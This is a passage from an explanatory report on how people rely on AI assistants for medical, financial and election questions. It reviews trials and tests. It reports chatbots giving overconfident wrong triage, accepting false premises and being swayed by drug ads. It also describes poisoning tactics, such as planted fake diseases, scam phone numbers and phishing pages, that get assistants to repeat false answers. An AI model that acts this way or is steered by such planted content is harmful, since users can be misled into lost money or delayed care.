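Knowing something about the subject also helps. Jones and colleagues looked at students' first conversation with the model, before they had any experience of it. On questions where students felt confident, the model won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions where they felt unsure, true and false arguments worked equally well, which is a concern because people mostly ask assistants about things they don't already know. People who enjoy thinking hard, as measured by a questionnaire, were also better at resisting false arguments.

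### Does a more accurate assistant solve the problem?

Some of this evidence is old. The car experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which couldn't search the web and made mistakes that current models would probably avoid. Jones and colleagues' first two experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude models are more recent. But a model's age affects how often it errs more than how people respond, and in most of these experiments the researchers arranged the errors. Newer models may also argue better. In the third student experiment, a conversation changed 42% of answers, while a bare statement of the "correct" answer changed only 17%.

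Better accuracy can reduce over-reliance overall, even if people stop checking. Suppose an assistant gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users catch four, so they accept six errors. A better version gets only two wrong, but its users now trust it completely and accept both. People can't accept more errors than the assistant makes, so any version that makes fewer than six would be an improvement.

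However, the errors that remain are harder to notice. When students received feedback in the third experiment, a model that had been wrong four times persuaded 21% of them to abandon a correct answer, while one that had been right four times persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. Real users may come to trust a model on easy questions where they get feedback, such as when a shop closes, and then trust it on questions about supplements, where they get none.

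Trusting an assistant that is usually right is reasonable as long as its remaining errors are accidental. But a manipulator can choose which answer will be wrong, and people are most likely to believe a false answer when the assistant has been right about everything else.

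## What happens when people rely on assistants for medical questions?

A model can have extensive medical knowledge without helping people make better medical decisions. The clearest evidence is an Oxford-led randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

### The Oxford trial

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each of them one or two of ten imaginary scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

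The researchers randomly split participants into four groups, which gave 600 responses each. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table combines their results with the control group's figures as reported in heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

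| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People who used a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing what to do. The 43% rate of correct choices was better than the 20% expected from guessing among five actions, but most people in every group chose wrongly, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Even someone who gave the model every detail and did exactly what it recommended would still have chosen the wrong action 44% of the time.

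### Where the conversation lost information

In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, compared with about 95% when the models were given the whole scenario. But at most 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition in their final answer. The larger drop therefore came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition.

The first loss happened partly because people left out necessary information. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete message, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. A doctor would have asked for more, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

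Small differences in wording also changed the advice people received. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss happened because people couldn't tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

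A chatbot's apparent confidence is a poor reason to believe it, but one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) had chatbots judge how urgent a case was and rate their own confidence. They rated it as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

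The usual tests of medical AI would not have revealed these problems. Bean and colleagues found several cases in which a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a subject, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. When they replaced the human participants with AI models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

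The trial has two main weaknesses. First, the participants weren't ill. They were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms, whereas a person with a real headache knows more about it but may also be frightened. Second, the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models would presumably do better with the full scenario, but only slightly, because the old ones already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Newer models have more room to improve at asking the right questions and making the answer clear.

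### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

Google has tested a remedy for the first loss. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two worked through the questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when a pain started and what makes it worse. The other two came up with their own follow-up questions.

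Each version listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted a list as correct if its top five included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a healthcare provider. The four versions that interviewed the user were, on average, about 28% more accurate than the one that didn't. The doctors' questions led to a correct list in 77.5% of cases and the chatbot's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

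For 517 of the participants, clinicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. The chatbot's list was the only one with the right diagnosis about 2.6 times as often as the clinician's was. This comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians, who couldn't examine the patient or ask questions. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis, and Google was testing its own product.

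The study is good evidence that a chatbot should interview people before it answers. It doesn't overturn the Oxford result, because there was no group without a chatbot and the researchers measured the accuracy of the list, not what people did with it. Users given an excellent list of five possible diagnoses may still fail, as the Oxford participants did, to work out which one to take seriously.

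Google has also tried a chatbot in a clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. That is encouraging, but 98 patients is a small sample. A chatbot that needed stopping in 3% of conversations would have about a 5% chance of getting through 98 without a stop. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

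Researchers have also registered a trial closer to the Oxford design, with members of the public in China. The trial, listed by Veeva, is designed to compare people who use DeepSeek with people who use an ordinary search engine to diagnose common illnesses and decide what care they need.

### How often does ChatGPT Health miss an emergency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, *Nature Medicine* published a test of how well it judges urgency. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the test as the first independent safety evaluation of the product. The researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians decided how soon each patient needed care. The researchers ran each case in 16 variations, for a total of 960 conversations, changing details such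 as the patient's race, the patient's insurance status, and whether someone had played down the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of the cases classed as clear emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the assistant told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

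ChatGPT Health is also supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. The researchers found that it pointed people to the line more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they planned to hurt themselves.

The assistant also raised false alarms, though milder ones. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the assistant never sent a patient without an emergency to the emergency department, but it told 64% of those who only needed to rest at home to do something more, such as book a doctor's appointment. This can waste a patient's morning, and with millions of people asking, it could burden a health system with a lot of unnecessary appointments.

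OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the test was a "misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in the real world. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI also argued that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context, but the researchers scored a single response to each case.

Independent evidence supports part of that objection. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reanalyzed the released data and found that the 52% rests on only four of the 60 cases, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis. Each case had 16 variations, and 33 of the resulting 64 answers rated the urgency too low. ChatGPT Health made this error in 28 of 32 asthma answers and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis answers, which is a much narrower finding than missing half of all emergencies.

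The original prompt also resembled an exam. It required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) without asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same four cases, but changed the wording and the answer format.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies underestimated |
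| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, with the full exam instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 20.8% |

In every "missed" emergency in the third row, the model advised the patient to get seen the same day, so the row is not good evidence that models are most dangerous when people talk to them normally. A typical answer to one ketoacidosis case told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale had no letter for this advice, so the judges, which were AI models, scored it as C, meaning a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

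The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma case in all 25 free-text answers, but in none of the 25 answers where it had to choose a lettered option.

The 52% therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but that doesn't mean the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI doesn't offer it in Australia, where they work. The newer models still scored badly in every format on the asthma case that gave only symptoms, although the physician who checked the answers doubted that it was an emergency. The re-examination also didn't cover the result on suicide warnings, which I would find the most worrying if it holds up.

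Most of the free-text answers (60%) made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. Such an answer protects only patients who do this and come back. OpenAI is right that the conversation isn't meant to end after one message, but the Oxford participants could continue for as long as they liked and still did no better than the control group.

Other alarming percentages also need careful interpretation. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites NOHARM, a study that tested models on 100 clinical cases against a standard set by 29 physicians. The advice had the potential to cause severe harm in 8.9% of cases for the best model, GPT 5.5, and 24.5% for the worst, Llama 4 Maverick. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that a fifth of the answers from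 five popular chatbots in another test were "highly problematic". Both results are bad, but they depend on which questions the testers chose, and neither measures how often chatbots' answers injure people.

### A disease that doesn't exist

The cases in those tests were imaginary, but nobody had planted false medical information for chatbots to find, as someone did with bixonimania. As *Nature* reported in April 2026, bixonimania is an invented disease that appeared in two preprints, which are papers posted online before expert review. Both preprints were full of signs that they were fake, but chatbots still described the disease as real. A journal paper then cited the work, and the journal later retracted that paper.

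The hoax was easy to start because the disease's name was a data void, so an assistant that looked it up would find only the fakes. A careful reader of the fakes would have noticed the warning signs, but a chatbot's summary leaves them out, so the person asking sees a plausible description of a disease.

The journal paper made things worse by giving the disease a second, more respectable source that cited the first. The SearchGEO researchers had to build such citation chains themselves, but here other authors completed the chain, presumably by accident. Retracting the paper doesn't necessarily undo the damage, because copies may remain online and a model may already have learned the claim.

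Bixonimania, an invented disease, is a less useful test now that it is famous. A search for the name should bring up reports of the hoax, so a current assistant can answer correctly without being any better at spotting other invented diseases.

A 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that models accepted false claims more readily in text that looked like a hospital discharge note than in social media posts. Trusting hospital notes is a sensible rule of thumb, but anyone can imitate their style, and a model can do it in seconds.

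Drug advertisements can change which treatment an AI assistant recommends, even when they are clearly labelled. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding an advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, or about one extra answer in eight. Some of those extra choices may have been medically reasonable, since the models already chose the drug in about a third of answers without the advertisement, but the patient would still be getting it because a company had paid for the space.

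### Who has actually been hurt, and who has been helped?

Well-documented injuries are much harder to find than failed tests. *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* reported one of the clearest in 2025. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, so it isn't certain what ChatGPT told him.

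Claims made in lawsuits are weaker evidence until a court has examined them. Healthcare Brew mentions a lawsuit that accuses ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach", which no court has yet established.

Research reviews show a lack of evidence about what happens after people get medical advice from a chatbot. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to self-diagnosis questions correct. The review notes that nobody measured whether such answers led to a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice relied largely on what people said they intended to do.

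The small number of documented injuries isn't very reassuring, because most injuries would be hard to detect. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to wait and they reach hospital two days late, the hospital will record the late arrival but probably not the chatbot's advice.

Benefits are just as hard to count. The evidence for them also consists largely of individual stories, and cases where an assistant misled someone are less likely to appear in a journal. Bean and colleagues note that accounts of patients diagnosing themselves correctly with AI are now common, and cite a newspaper report about a child whose chronic pain 17 doctors had failed to explain. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* describes a 57-year-old woman with recurring stomach pain whose tests had found nothing specific. After more than 100 exchanges with her, DeepSeek suggested somatic symptom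 disorder, a psychiatric condition involving distressing physical symptoms, and she got a referral to psychiatry.

Whether an assistant does more good than harm also depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose it misses 20% of emergencies. Among 1,000 people with an emergency who have no access to a doctor and would have recognised only half of the emergencies themselves, using the assistant cuts the number missed from 500 to 200. Among 1,000 who would otherwise have seen a doctor who misses 5%, it raises the number missed from 50 to 200. With these invented figures, the assistant prevents 300 missed emergencies in the first group and causes 150 in the second, so it does net harm only if the second group is more than twice as large as the first. Many people belong to neither group because they ask the assistant and also see a doctor.

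People who can't get to a doctor would otherwise rely on a search engine and their own judgement, so the Oxford control group is a better comparison for them than a doctor. Compared with that group, the 2024 chatbots made no difference to what people decided to do and left them with a worse idea of what might be wrong. A chatbot that conducts a proper interview might well do better.

These people are also less likely to have test results to give the assistant. In the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, the models' assessments of urgency were acceptable in 84.7% of cases that included measurements such as blood tests, but in only 72.6% of cases that gave symptoms alone. Advice to go to hospital if a ketone reading is high is of little help to someone without a meter, unless it includes what to do if they can't check, as the better answers did.

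## What happens when people rely on assistants for financial questions?

People ask assistants three main kinds of financial question. They ask for facts and rules, such as this year's tax allowance or a fund's fees. They ask for personal advice, such as how to invest or which debt to pay off first. They also ask for a firm's contact details, such as a bank's website or telephone number. An answer about a rule may be out of date, advice can be poor even if every statement in it is true, and a wrong telephone number can connect the caller to a scammer.

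The evidence on financial questions is weaker than in medicine. No financial study seems to have compared people with and without a chatbot on the same problems, as the Oxford trial did for medicine, and several of the most quoted figures come from companies with a commercial interest.

### Facts and rules

In 2026, the British consumer organisation Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five AI tools. Its experts marked every answer out of 20 on each of five criteria. Average marks for accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These are marks for quality, so they don't mean that 42% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. All five tools scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, and Perplexity had the widest gap, at 10 percentage points. This is awkward because readers usually can't judge an answer's accuracy the way they can judge its clarity.

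The tools did best on simple questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as how much the state pension is worth. They did worse when the facts had changed. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that hadn't applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT sent people with a lost pension to an advice service that no longer exists. When the testers asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT invented a product, and none of the others found the best rate.

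Other answers were about the wrong country. ChatGPT and Gemini said travel insurers look back 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions, but British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A traveller who believed the chatbot and didn't mention last year's heart trouble could have a claim refused.

Google objected that 15 questions aren't a representative sample, and OpenAI said its own tests of ChatGPT with search switched on gave different results. Google's objection is reasonable. In Which?'s earlier test in September 2025, Perplexity scored highest of six tools, with 71% overall on 40 questions about money, law, health and travel. In the 2026 money test, it tied for last with 60%. The products may have changed between tests, but rankings that shift this much don't help people much in choosing a chatbot.

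In the 2025 test, the researchers also put a deliberate mistake in a question, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a British tax-free savings or investment account, and the allowance was only £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in £5,000 too much and break the tax rules. As with the question about deaths in the river Tisza, the assistants accepted a false premise instead of correcting it.

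Saturn, a British financial technology firm, tested 18 models on 121 questions, and *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that they failed in 57% of cases. That figure includes incomplete answers as well as incorrect ones, according to *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026). It also depends on how Saturn chose its questions and how much an answer had to include to count as complete. One answer about pensions, from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. The failure rate was 88% for complex questions. Harder questions plausibly produce more errors, and experts interviewed for *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (Bisaha, 2026) said much the same.

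### Advice that leaves something out

An incomplete answer to a financial question can cost the user thousands of pounds. Suppose someone asks where to invest £10,000 for twenty years, and the assistant recommends a sensible fund without mentioning that it charges one percentage point a year more than a nearly identical one. If the cheaper fund grows by 6% a year after fees and the recommended fund by 5%, the investment ends up worth £32,071 in the cheaper fund and £26,533 in the recommended one. The omission costs the user £5,538, which is 17% of the cheaper fund's final value and more than half of the original investment.

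Every sentence in that answer could be true and supported by its citation, so checking the claims one by one wouldn't reveal the omission. The investor probably wouldn't notice it either, since the fund still more than doubles in value. In the 2026 Which? test, several answers to a request for investment tips had similar omissions, leaving out the risks of investing or the standard advice to hold shares for at least five years.

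The broad direction of the advice seems good, though. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers then simulated whole lifetimes. For each year of a simulated person's life, they took a request from a real person of similar age, income and employment status, updated the figures, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the advice into amounts to save and invest.

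Following the advice would bring respondents closer to what economists recommend than their actual behaviour did. Nearly everyone who followed it would own shares, mostly through diversified funds rather than single companies or crypto, and would gradually reduce their holdings after 45. Virtually all would have more than $10,000 in savings by 30. Gemini 3 Flash and a newer OpenAI model gave similar results.

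GPT-5.2's advice was weaker in its details. It relied on round numbers and rules of thumb, told retired people to spend too little, and told people who had lost their jobs to cut back sharply even when they had enough savings not to. A more structured request that mentioned lifetime planning reduced some of these faults, so people who already know what to ask get better advice.

Chatbots can also appear to tailor their advice more than they do. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients with different ages, incomes, savings and plans, and had four OpenAI models build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They measured how well each client characteristic predicted the recommendation. In most of the models, clients' self-described appetite for risk carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. The largest model, GPT-5.4, spread the weight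 more evenly. Someone who enjoys risk but needs the money for a house deposit next year should mostly hold cash, but a model that bases its advice mainly on appetite for risk may recommend shares.

Human advisers don't set a very high standard. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that advisers also tailor portfolios only a little to their clients. Choukhmane and colleagues cite other work on advisers' high costs and conflicts of interest. They also cite a comparison by Rumpf and colleagues in which language models responded far more to risk preferences than people did, but gave less consistent answers.

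### How far people follow it

Choi's team ran the most relevant experiment. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided an imaginary pension pot among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw either a risky portfolio generated by GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one generated by GPT-4o, and could change their own. Both models had received the same information.

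After seeing the recommendation, 81% of people changed their portfolio. Almost all of them moved towards the recommendation, but only about halfway. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final choices. A short explanation of the reasoning had no detectable effect.

People who saw the risky portfolio took more risk and had higher expected returns. The researchers found no difference in the Sharpe ratio, the extra return a portfolio earns for each unit of risk. So the choice of model affected how much risk people took with their retirement money but did not make them better investors.

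Following advice only partly limits both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice. Real people would probably gain less than Choukhmane's simulated investors, who followed all of GPT-5.2's recommendations every year. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot where to start, the Korean participants could see the figures for all eleven products and had already made their own choice.

There is less evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice more readily than a person's. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize with charity after chatting with ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed their decisions. The result may not carry over to pensions, because the human advisers weren't professionals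 and how much to give away is a matter of values.

The evidence on actual losses is weak. PBS News' *Take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 19% of 2,000 American adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. That share is larger than the share Gallup found using AI for financial guidance in a year (13% or 14% of adults). Pearl.com, which ran the survey, sells access to human professionals. A $100 loss also doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because an investor can lose that much on good advice in a bad month.

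### People without an adviser

Most people would not consult a professional if they didn't use a chatbot. The FCA's Mills Review estimates that British savers keep £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest. One extra percentage point of interest on that money would be worth £3 billion a year. An assistant can help someone who earns almost nothing on their savings without finding the best account, so even the tools that failed the Which? question on savings rates could be useful. They could also help someone with no emergency savings by telling them to build some up.

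However, the people with the most to gain may get slightly worse advice. In Choukhmane's simulations, wealth at age 60 was around 5% higher when requests were written by people with high financial literacy scores than by people with low scores. There were similar gaps between people who had used AI for financial guidance before and those who hadn't, and between men and women. Some of this may be reasonable, because a person who writes that shares frighten them should perhaps own fewer. But when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to identical requests, GPT-5.2 recommended that the men put more in diversified share funds, which accounted for a third of the gender gap in those funds.

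Debt is the biggest gap in the research. People who seek debt advice often use AI for it, yet Choukhmane's simulations leave out credit management and the Korean experiment was about pensions. Tips for paying off debt were among the best answers in the 2026 Which? test, but they answered only one question, and giving general tips is easier than telling someone with four creditors whom to pay first.

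### The same tip for everyone

Suppose investors normally trade £50,000 of a small company's shares a day. An assistant mentions the company to a million people who ask for investment ideas, and one in a thousand buys £200 worth. Together they order £200,000 of shares, which is four days of normal trading. The people willing to sell at the current price soon run out, and later buyers have to pay more. The same orders would not visibly change the share price of a company with £500 million of shares traded each day.

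Anyone who already owned the small company's shares could sell them to these buyers at the higher price, and the buyers would lose money when the price fell back. That gives a manipulator a reason to plant the tip. In the SearchGEO experiment, false pages got models to endorse an invented brand in about 5% of finance cases. A rising price can also lead to news stories, which the assistant may then retrieve as further evidence that the shares are worth buying.

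The Mills Review warns that shared reliance on similar models could lead to herding. Ross and Lo's results give some support to this. They scored how similar each pair of clients' portfolios was. For GPT-5.4, the average score was 0.36 without web search and 0.43 with it, which correspond to two portfolios having about 53% and 60% of their money in the same products. Search made the portfolios more alike in three of the four models, apparently because it led the models to the same popular products. Some overlap was unavoidable, though, because there were only 20 products to choose from.

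Neither that study nor the Korean one examined market prices, so they can't show whether chatbots have already moved the price of an asset. Choukhmane's findings suggest this is less likely in ordinary use, because GPT-5.2 mostly recommended diversified funds, which spread money over many companies. The danger is greater when people ask for a hot tip or someone has planted one.

### Directions to a firm

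Giving the wrong address for a bank's login page can be the most dangerous mistake an assistant makes on a financial question, even though the request seems among the easiest to answer. The model may make up a plausible address if it answers from what it learned in training, or find a page built by criminals if it searches.

Netcraft, a company that sells protection against online fraud, has tested both, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* and *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) reports a third test, by a company called Podqi, which covered shops rather than banks.

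| Test | Questions | Bad result | How common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netcraft, 2025 | Login pages of 50 brands, put to GPT-4.1 models | Address the brand didn't control | 34% of 97 different domains |
| Netcraft, June 2026 | Login pages of large banks and retailers, put to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Link to a malicious site | 1.7% of 2,905 answers |
| Podqi, 2026 | Where to buy from about 151 brands, put to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity | Fake or otherwise risky shop | 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's, 15% of Perplexity's |

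Netcraft counted each domain once in the first test, however often the models gave it, so the result doesn't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could be sent to the wrong site. A model that gave the right address 99 times and a wrong one once would score 50%. Most of the wrong domains were also inactive, so they would be dangerous only if a criminal registered them.

The 1.7% in the second test is lower but more worrying, because these links led to sites that attackers controlled at the time. The answers contained about seven links each, and 0.28% of all links were malicious. If a million people asked such questions and each clicked one link at random, about 2,800 would reach a malicious site. But people tend to click the first link, and in one Copilot answer that was a fake login page for the American bank Wells Fargo. People who ask for a login page are also likely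 to click a link, because they have no other use for the answer.

Customers of small banks may be at greater risk. In the 2025 test, the models did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global banks, probably because less had been written about the smaller institutions. Podqi found the same with small shopping brands. Of the answers in its test that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it.

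A false telephone number is harder to spot than a false web address, which sometimes contains a suspicious spelling. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes criminals who publish false customer-service numbers for real companies across the web so that AI tools will repeat them. The researchers found campaigns aimed at 374 brands, including the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts appear every day, some on government and university websites.

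OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) records people who lost money after calling numbers from AI Overviews, and Couch-Friedman's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) describes travellers cheated of thousands of dollars. A count of targeted brands doesn't show how often assistants give out false phone numbers.

Google says its protections are "highly effective" at keeping scams out of AI Overviews, according to Moneywise. When the Israeli researchers reported their findings, Google replied that its reward programme for security flaws didn't cover misleading AI answers, and OpenAI closed the report because it couldn't reproduce the results. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, but a scam that appeared in one answer in fifty would still reach many people.

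Bank impersonation can cost far more than a bad savings rate. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) reports more than 5,100 complaints between January and November 2025 and losses of over $262 million, about $51,000 per complaint. The figures include businesses as well as individuals and don't show how many cases began with an AI answer.

### What regulators tell consumers

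The FCA warns that people who act on a general chatbot's tips have no safety net if things go wrong. In its survey of young investors, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation from official schemes if the advice was bad. More of them trusted AI tools (56%) than the press (46%). Chen reports that FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, expects firms to have people review what their AI tells customers, but that doesn't protect someone who asks ChatGPT instead of a broker.

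The FCA also advises people to ask the AI for its sources and then check the information themselves. In the same survey, 86% understood that they should check sources, though few people open them. The advice works well for a tax allowance, which anyone can look up on a government website, but less well for a telephone number, because the source may be a criminal's post on a university's site. It is safer to call the number on the back of a bank card than one an assistant finds.

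## What happens when people rely on assistants for political questions?

Because elections have fixed dates, a voter who acts on a wrong answer usually can't correct the mistake until the next one. The risk of a wrong answer depends on the question. Questions about how to vote have correct answers, which election offices publish. Questions about who is standing do too, but the answers change as candidates enter and drop out. Nobody can publish a correct answer about whom to choose, and many people want to influence that choice.

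Most of the recent evidence comes from the United States, which held midterm elections for Congress and many state offices on 3 November 2026.

### How to vote

Chatbots used to answer basic voting questions badly. In early 2024, a group at Columbia University asked five models questions such as where to find the nearest polling place and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate, PBS reported.

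States United's *AI and Elections* suggests that assistants now make far fewer factual errors about elections. States United, an American non-profit that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews in September and October 2025. It asked how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were, and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026 it asked a longer list of questions about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found no factual errors in the 402 answers.

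The improvement is probably real, because the second list was broader than the first. Google's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because, around 2 February, Google began answering many election queries with a list of links instead of a written summary. Such a list makes no claims that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 answers were lists of links.

States United regards the new format as a loss for voters because it no longer includes the explanation. But the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, so comparing sources is again up to voters. When the researchers asked Google's AI why the format changed, its answer included accuracy, publishers' concerns and making money, but a model's answer is poor evidence of its maker's motives.

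ChatGPT named the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers, so a voter could get the right steps for registering without learning where to register. The exception was the question about the nearest polling place, where the figure was 88.2%. ChatGPT didn't have the voter's address, so it could do little except point to the state's lookup tool. Google's written summaries named the state site 55.6% of the time. States United scored the link lists at zero on this measure, which seems harsh, since they averaged between one and two links to state government pages.

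Harder questions produced more errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 with 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish. The researchers, who worked for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, consulted election officials on what voters ask. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong.

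Many of the errors came from rules that had recently changed. In Arizona, election officials contact voters whose signature on a postal ballot doesn't match their records, and the voter has a few days to confirm it. Five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days after the election instead of five calendar days. For an election on Tuesday 3 November, the correct deadline is Sunday the 8th and the old one would be Tuesday the 10th, so a voter who trusted the answer could try to confirm their signature two days late. In Minnesota, any adult US citizen has been able to witness an absentee ballot since 2024, but models often gave the old rule that the witness must be a registered voter in the state or a notary. Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave the date of Election Day as 4 November.

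The researchers say that the 12% of answers with outdated or wrong facts could seriously mislead a voter. But they also marked an answer as incomplete if someone following it could miss a deadline, be turned away or have a ballot rejected, which sounds just as serious. If those answers are counted too, up to 29% of the answers could have led someone to lose their vote.

The choice of assistant made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 61% and 66%. It also mattered whether the model looked anything up, as only a third of the answers without citations were complete. The researchers asked each model each question once, and reached all but Meta's through APIs, the interfaces meant for programmers, so the consumer products may behave differently.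 Claude's consumer product, for instance, shows a banner that sends people with election questions to TurboVote, a non-partisan voter information service, which the test would have missed.

Answers in Spanish were worse than those in English, with only 55% accurate and complete. Most of the gap came from omissions. The Spanish answers were at least as long, but more often left out details such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. For "Can I vote by mail?", 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Someone who reads little English also has fewer ways to notice what is missing.

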